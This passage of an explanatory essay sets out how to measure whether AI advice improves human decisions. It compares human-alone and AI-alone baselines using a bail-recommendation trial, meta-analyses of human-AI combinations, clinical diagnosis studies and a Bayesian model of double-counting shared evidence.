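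The researchers count release as correct if the person would commit no new crime once released, and cash bail as correct if the person would commit one. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime if released, and a false negative is the release of someone who then commits one.

When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it. Later arrest records therefore show false negatives but not false positives. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe. It prevents anyone from calculating the judge's error rate, with or without the advice.

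Random assignment still makes it possible to calculate how much the advice changed that error rate. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either releases such a person, which is correct, or imposes unnecessary bail. Therefore:

change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the advice, the judge releases 750, of whom 570 commit no new crime and 180 do. With the advice, the judge releases 740, of whom 565 commit no new crime and 175 do. The advice prevented 5 false negatives and added 5 false positives, so the total number of errors is unchanged, although nobody knows that total for either group. The researchers used only first arrests to reduce the chance that advice in one case affected the next.

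In the real trial, the rise of about 5.6 percentage points in agreement with the formula did not measurably improve accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts show that the recommendation moved decisions in both directions. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 52% of cases after seeing the recommendation and 43% without seeing it. When the formula recommended release, the judge imposed cash bail in 11% of cases with the recommendation and 15% without. These shifts almost cancelled out, and the judge released 705 people in each group. The formula therefore gets about zero credit under the human-alone baseline, even though it influenced the judge.

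### What the formula would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the court automatically followed the formula's recommendations. But the researchers could calculate a recommendation for every case, and where it matched the judge's decision, the formula alone would have done equally well. In the group without advice, the judge released 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and their later records show whether the judge or the formula was right.

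In that group, 89 people got cash bail although the formula recommended release, and we can't know how many of them would have committed new crimes if released. If none would have, the formula would have avoided 89 of the judge's errors, but if all would have, it would have made 89 errors that the judge avoided. With 943 people in the group, the difference between the two error rates could lie in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining both groups and using details of the cases, but they can't reduce it to a single number.

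The range was narrow enough to show that the formula alone would impose more unnecessary bail (false positives) than the judge. The two did not differ clearly in false negatives. The judge alone is therefore preferable if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. At lower ratios, the data don't show which is better. The formula was not clearly preferable at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

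For anyone who accepts a ratio of 1.78 or more, both baselines favour the human, because the advice doesn't measurably improve the judge's accuracy and replacing the judge with the formula makes decisions worse. Someone who thinks a new crime is much worse than unnecessary bail can accept only that the advice didn't help.

Anyone can also test systems that played no part in the trial by running them on the same cases. The researchers gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model, and it too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. Llama 3 is now far behind the best models, and it didn't see the full case file, so this is weak evidence about what a current model could do.

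The results come from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Their definition of a correct decision is also incomplete, because it counts cash bail as correct for everyone who would have committed a new crime after release, including people whom bail would not have stopped.

### One set of experiments, two verdicts

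The two baselines more often lead to different conclusions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

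Subtracting the better solo result from the joint result leaves the smaller of the two marginal contributions, which for the invented pair is the doctor's 5 recoveries. A negative average therefore means that, typically, at least one party made the result worse than the other would have achieved alone. The method probably exaggerates this slightly, because when two solo results are close, the higher one tends to be the one that chance favoured, which makes the baseline a little too high.

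Which party did better alone made a large difference. When people were better, the pair beat both solo performers by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | AI's credit | People's credit |
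|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |

In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. Participants improved on the AI's bird identifications, but when they overruled its judgments about whether hotel reviews were fake, they made the results worse overall.

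Pairs did 0.27 worse than the better solo performer when choosing among fixed options, but 0.19 better when creating something such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. A later reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found that explanations were associated with gains when participants learned whether their answers were right, and with losses when they didn't. This suggests that people need feedback to learn which explanations to trust, but the studies also differed in other ways.

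The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most tested classifiers and other systems that do not generate text. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the results from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall gain or loss from combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, which might have suggested that the losses were disappearing.

A new analysis limited to generative AI doesn't support that hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20.

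Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the comparison with the AI alone. The two averages therefore come from largely different experiments, unlike those in the 2024 analysis. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that small studies that found little or no gain went unpublished. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Because they accepted only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models tested were probably a generation or more old by October 2026.

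The studies vary so much that neither average predicts what will happen in a particular hospital, but they show how often the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. A report that compares people using AI only with people working alone will usually be favourable, even when the people are making the AI's answers worse.

### Language models in medicine

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only conventional resources such as search engines. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Subtracting the score of physicians without GPT-4 from the joint score gives GPT-4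 a credit of about 2 points, and subtracting the score of GPT-4 alone gives the physicians who used it a credit of about −14. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes the comparison with the model alone as exploratory.

A more structured form of collaboration did better. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, then the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI's credit is therefore 7 to 10 percentage points. Neither joint result differed significantly from that of the AI alone, so the clinicians' credit is too close to zero to tell whether it is positive or negative.

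In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with passages from medical texts, rated whether the passages supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

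Because every question had a known answer, the published counts are enough to fill in a real version of the table for the invented doctor:

| Who was right alone | Decisions | Right, physician alone | Right, AI alone | Right, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 473 | 473 | 467 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 48 | 0 | 31 |
| Only the AI | 171 | 0 | 171 | 110 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
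| Total | 736 | 521 | 644 | 608 |

Together, the physicians and the AI gave 608 right answers, compared with 521 for the physicians alone and 644 for the AI alone. The AI's credit is therefore 608 − 521 = 87 right answers, or 11.8 percentage points, and the physicians' credit is 608 − 644 = −36, or −4.9 points. The physicians answered correctly in 31 cases that the AI alone would have got wrong, and incorrectly in 67 that it would have got right. In 61 of those 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt the AI's right one.

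The passages made the AI persuasive even when it was wrong. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting passages at random.

The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so some of the improvement may have come simply from reconsidering. The physicians worked with Llama 4 Scout, which the researchers chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. On a larger set of similar questions, GPT-5 with the same search system answered 93.0% correctly. Replacing Llama 4 Scout with a stronger model could help the physicians, but it would also raise the AI-alone score they would have to beat.

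Assistance from an accurate AI doesn't always help. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of them at separating diseased from healthy patients, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. The suggested explanation was that the radiologists gave its output too little weight.

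### How much an ideal combination could achieve

Beating the better solo performer is a minimum, and a pair that manages it may still be far from the best it could do. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore add an upper reference point:

- The rational baseline is the better of the two solo results.
- The rational benchmark is the expected result of an ideal decider who sees the case and both recommendations and always picks the one more likely to be right.

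The pair's result can then be placed on a scale between them:

share of the possible gain = (joint result − baseline) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

For the invented doctor, the baseline is 80 recoveries. Someone who always knew whether to trust the doctor or the AI would reach 58 + 7 + 22 = 87. The pair reached 85, which is 5 of the 7 possible extra recoveries, or 71%. The benchmark of 87 assumes a choice between the two recommendations, so a doctor could exceed it if a wrong recommendation prompted them to think of a third, correct treatment.

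Guo and colleagues split the shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They separate the two by calculating what an ideal decision-maker would achieve if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

Of the 29 patients for whom only one party is right, the invented doctor follows the AI for 20. An ideal decider would follow it for 22. If limited to 20, the ideal decider would get the same 85 recoveries as the doctor, so the doctor's shortfall of 2 is all reliance loss. Another doctor might follow the AI for exactly 22 of the 29 but accept 4 wrong recommendations and reject 4 right ones. This doctor would get 79 recoveries, with no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 8. Advice to trust the AI more or less would not address that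 loss.

The same calculation works for the physicians who answered questions about skin conditions. The baseline is 644 right answers and the benchmark with perfect hindsight is 692, but the physicians reached only 608. In the 219 decisions where only the physician or only the AI was right alone, the physicians followed the AI at most 127 times, while an ideal decider would have followed it 171 times. Of the 84 right answers separating the physicians from the benchmark, they lost about 44 by following the AI too seldom. They lost the other 40 by following it in the wrong cases or abandoning a right answer that the AI shared. Overall, the physicians relied on the AI too little, although some also made mistakes by trusting it when it was wrong.

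Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, and the pairs did better than either alone. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations led people to rely on the AI too much.

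On the new scale, the pairs had achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decider would, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making people generally more suspicious of the AI would have helped little. The benchmark in this analysis assumes hindsight about each question, which exaggerates what a real person could achieve, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

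A formula, rather than a person, can also combine the two judgments. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* gave equal weight to the AI's probability and a senior clinician's stated confidence. The combined score was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 96.8% for senior clinicians alone and an average of 97% for the AI alone. The combined score doesn't show what the clinicians would have decided after seeing the AI's output, so it isn't comparable with the joint results in the other studies.

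### When a better AI gives less help

How much a person can gain from an AI also depends on whether the AI has information the person lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this by treating the evidence in a case as many small, equally informative clues, of which the person has some and the AI has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

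The most an AI can add for an ideal user is the value of both sets of information together minus the value of the person's information alone. A real user gets less:

actual benefit = value the AI's information adds − loss from using it imperfectly

Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's opinion as independent evidence when it isn't. For example, a doctor sees a shadow on an X-ray, and the AI flags the same shadow. The doctor takes this as confirmation and becomes too confident, although both judgments are based on the same shadow.

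Let *p*, *h* and *a* be the strength of the general prior knowledge, the person's information and the AI's information. Strength here means precision, the inverse of the variance. With *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*, the expected squared error of a person who double-counts in this way is:

error = 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

The person alone has an error of 1/(*p* + *h*), and the AI alone has an error of 1/(*p* + *a*). In the table, the doctor has 30 clues and prior knowledge is worth another 30, with *p* and *h* both set to 1. Lower numbers are better.

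| AI's clues | Of these, known to the doctor | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI, double-counting | Doctor with AI, ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 42 | 28 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

In the top three rows, the overlap is two thirds. The weakest AI makes the doctor slightly worse, the middle one makes the pair better than either alone, and the strongest does better alone than with the doctor. The AI in the last row is weaker alone than the one with 30 clues, but it helps the doctor much more because all its clues are new to the doctor. A hospital that chose between these two AIs by testing each alone would pick the one that helps the doctor less.

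More generally, any AI helps even a doctor who double-counts if the overlap is below one half, but a weak AI does harm if the overlap is above one half. In this example, when the overlap exceeds three quarters, the doctor with AI never beats the better of the two alone. An ideal user always does at least as well as either solo performer, so every loss in the model comes from misusing the AI.

Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between the AI's clues and what people already know depends mainly on the field. If an AI improves by drawing more clues from the same pool of records, the share that doctors already know stays about the same. That share would change if the AI gained access to new kinds of data or doctors began looking for different evidence. If neither happens and people keep double-counting the shared clues, an improving AI eventually does better alone than with a person.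 This fits the poor joint results in experiments where the AI was stronger than the people, but other kinds of misuse could produce the same pattern.

Two unimpressive opinions can be valuable together if their errors rarely overlap. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. With a positive flag from only one of them, the chance of disease is 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag the person and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. If treatment is justified only when both flag the person, removing either the doctor or the AI removes the entire benefit.

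These results come from a model, and the overlap has yet to be measured in real clinics. Double-counting is also only one way to misuse advice. The radiologists who gave the AI too little weight seem to have had a different problem, and warning them about shared evidence might make it worse.

### What a study needs to record

Every baseline requires the final decision and its result in each case. The other requirements differ:

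| Baseline | What else to record |
|---|---|
| Human alone | Unaided decisions in comparable cases, and what other help people could use |
| Unchecked AI | The AI's recommendation in every case, including those where nobody saw it |
| Random action | The available options, how likely each is under the baseline, and the result each would give |
| Status quo | What happens if nobody intervenes, and the results of that default |

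Many studies leave out one of the three results. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct emergency diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Those figures show which did better alone, but not what either would add to the other. If physicians using the model reached 60%, the model's credit would be 5 points (60 − 55) and the physicians' would be −7 (60 − 67). If they reached 75%, the credits would be 20 and 8.

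A trial in Kenya has the opposite gap, since it can't show how the AI would have done alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, and after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. This is better evidence about patients' health than any score on written cases. In such trials, the software could store a recommendation for each patient in the control group without showing it to the clinician. Researchers could then put bounds on the AI's solo result, as in Dane County, and the bounds would be tighter the more often clinicians had made the same choice as the AI.

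Where cases have known answers, researchers should publish how often the person and the AI were both right, only one was right, or neither was, along with the joint result for each group. Averages alone would have hidden the 67 spoiled decisions about skin conditions. Reporting the number of answer options is also useful. With four or five options, a random answer is right 20% to 25% of the time, so the physicians and the AI together scored about 58 to 63 percentage points above chance.

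Readers also need the number of each kind of error, because they may disagree with the researchers about how much worse one kind is than another. A study should also state which version of the AI it tested, when people made the unaided decisions and how long the participants had been using AI, since the human-alone baseline can shift as people get used to using AI.
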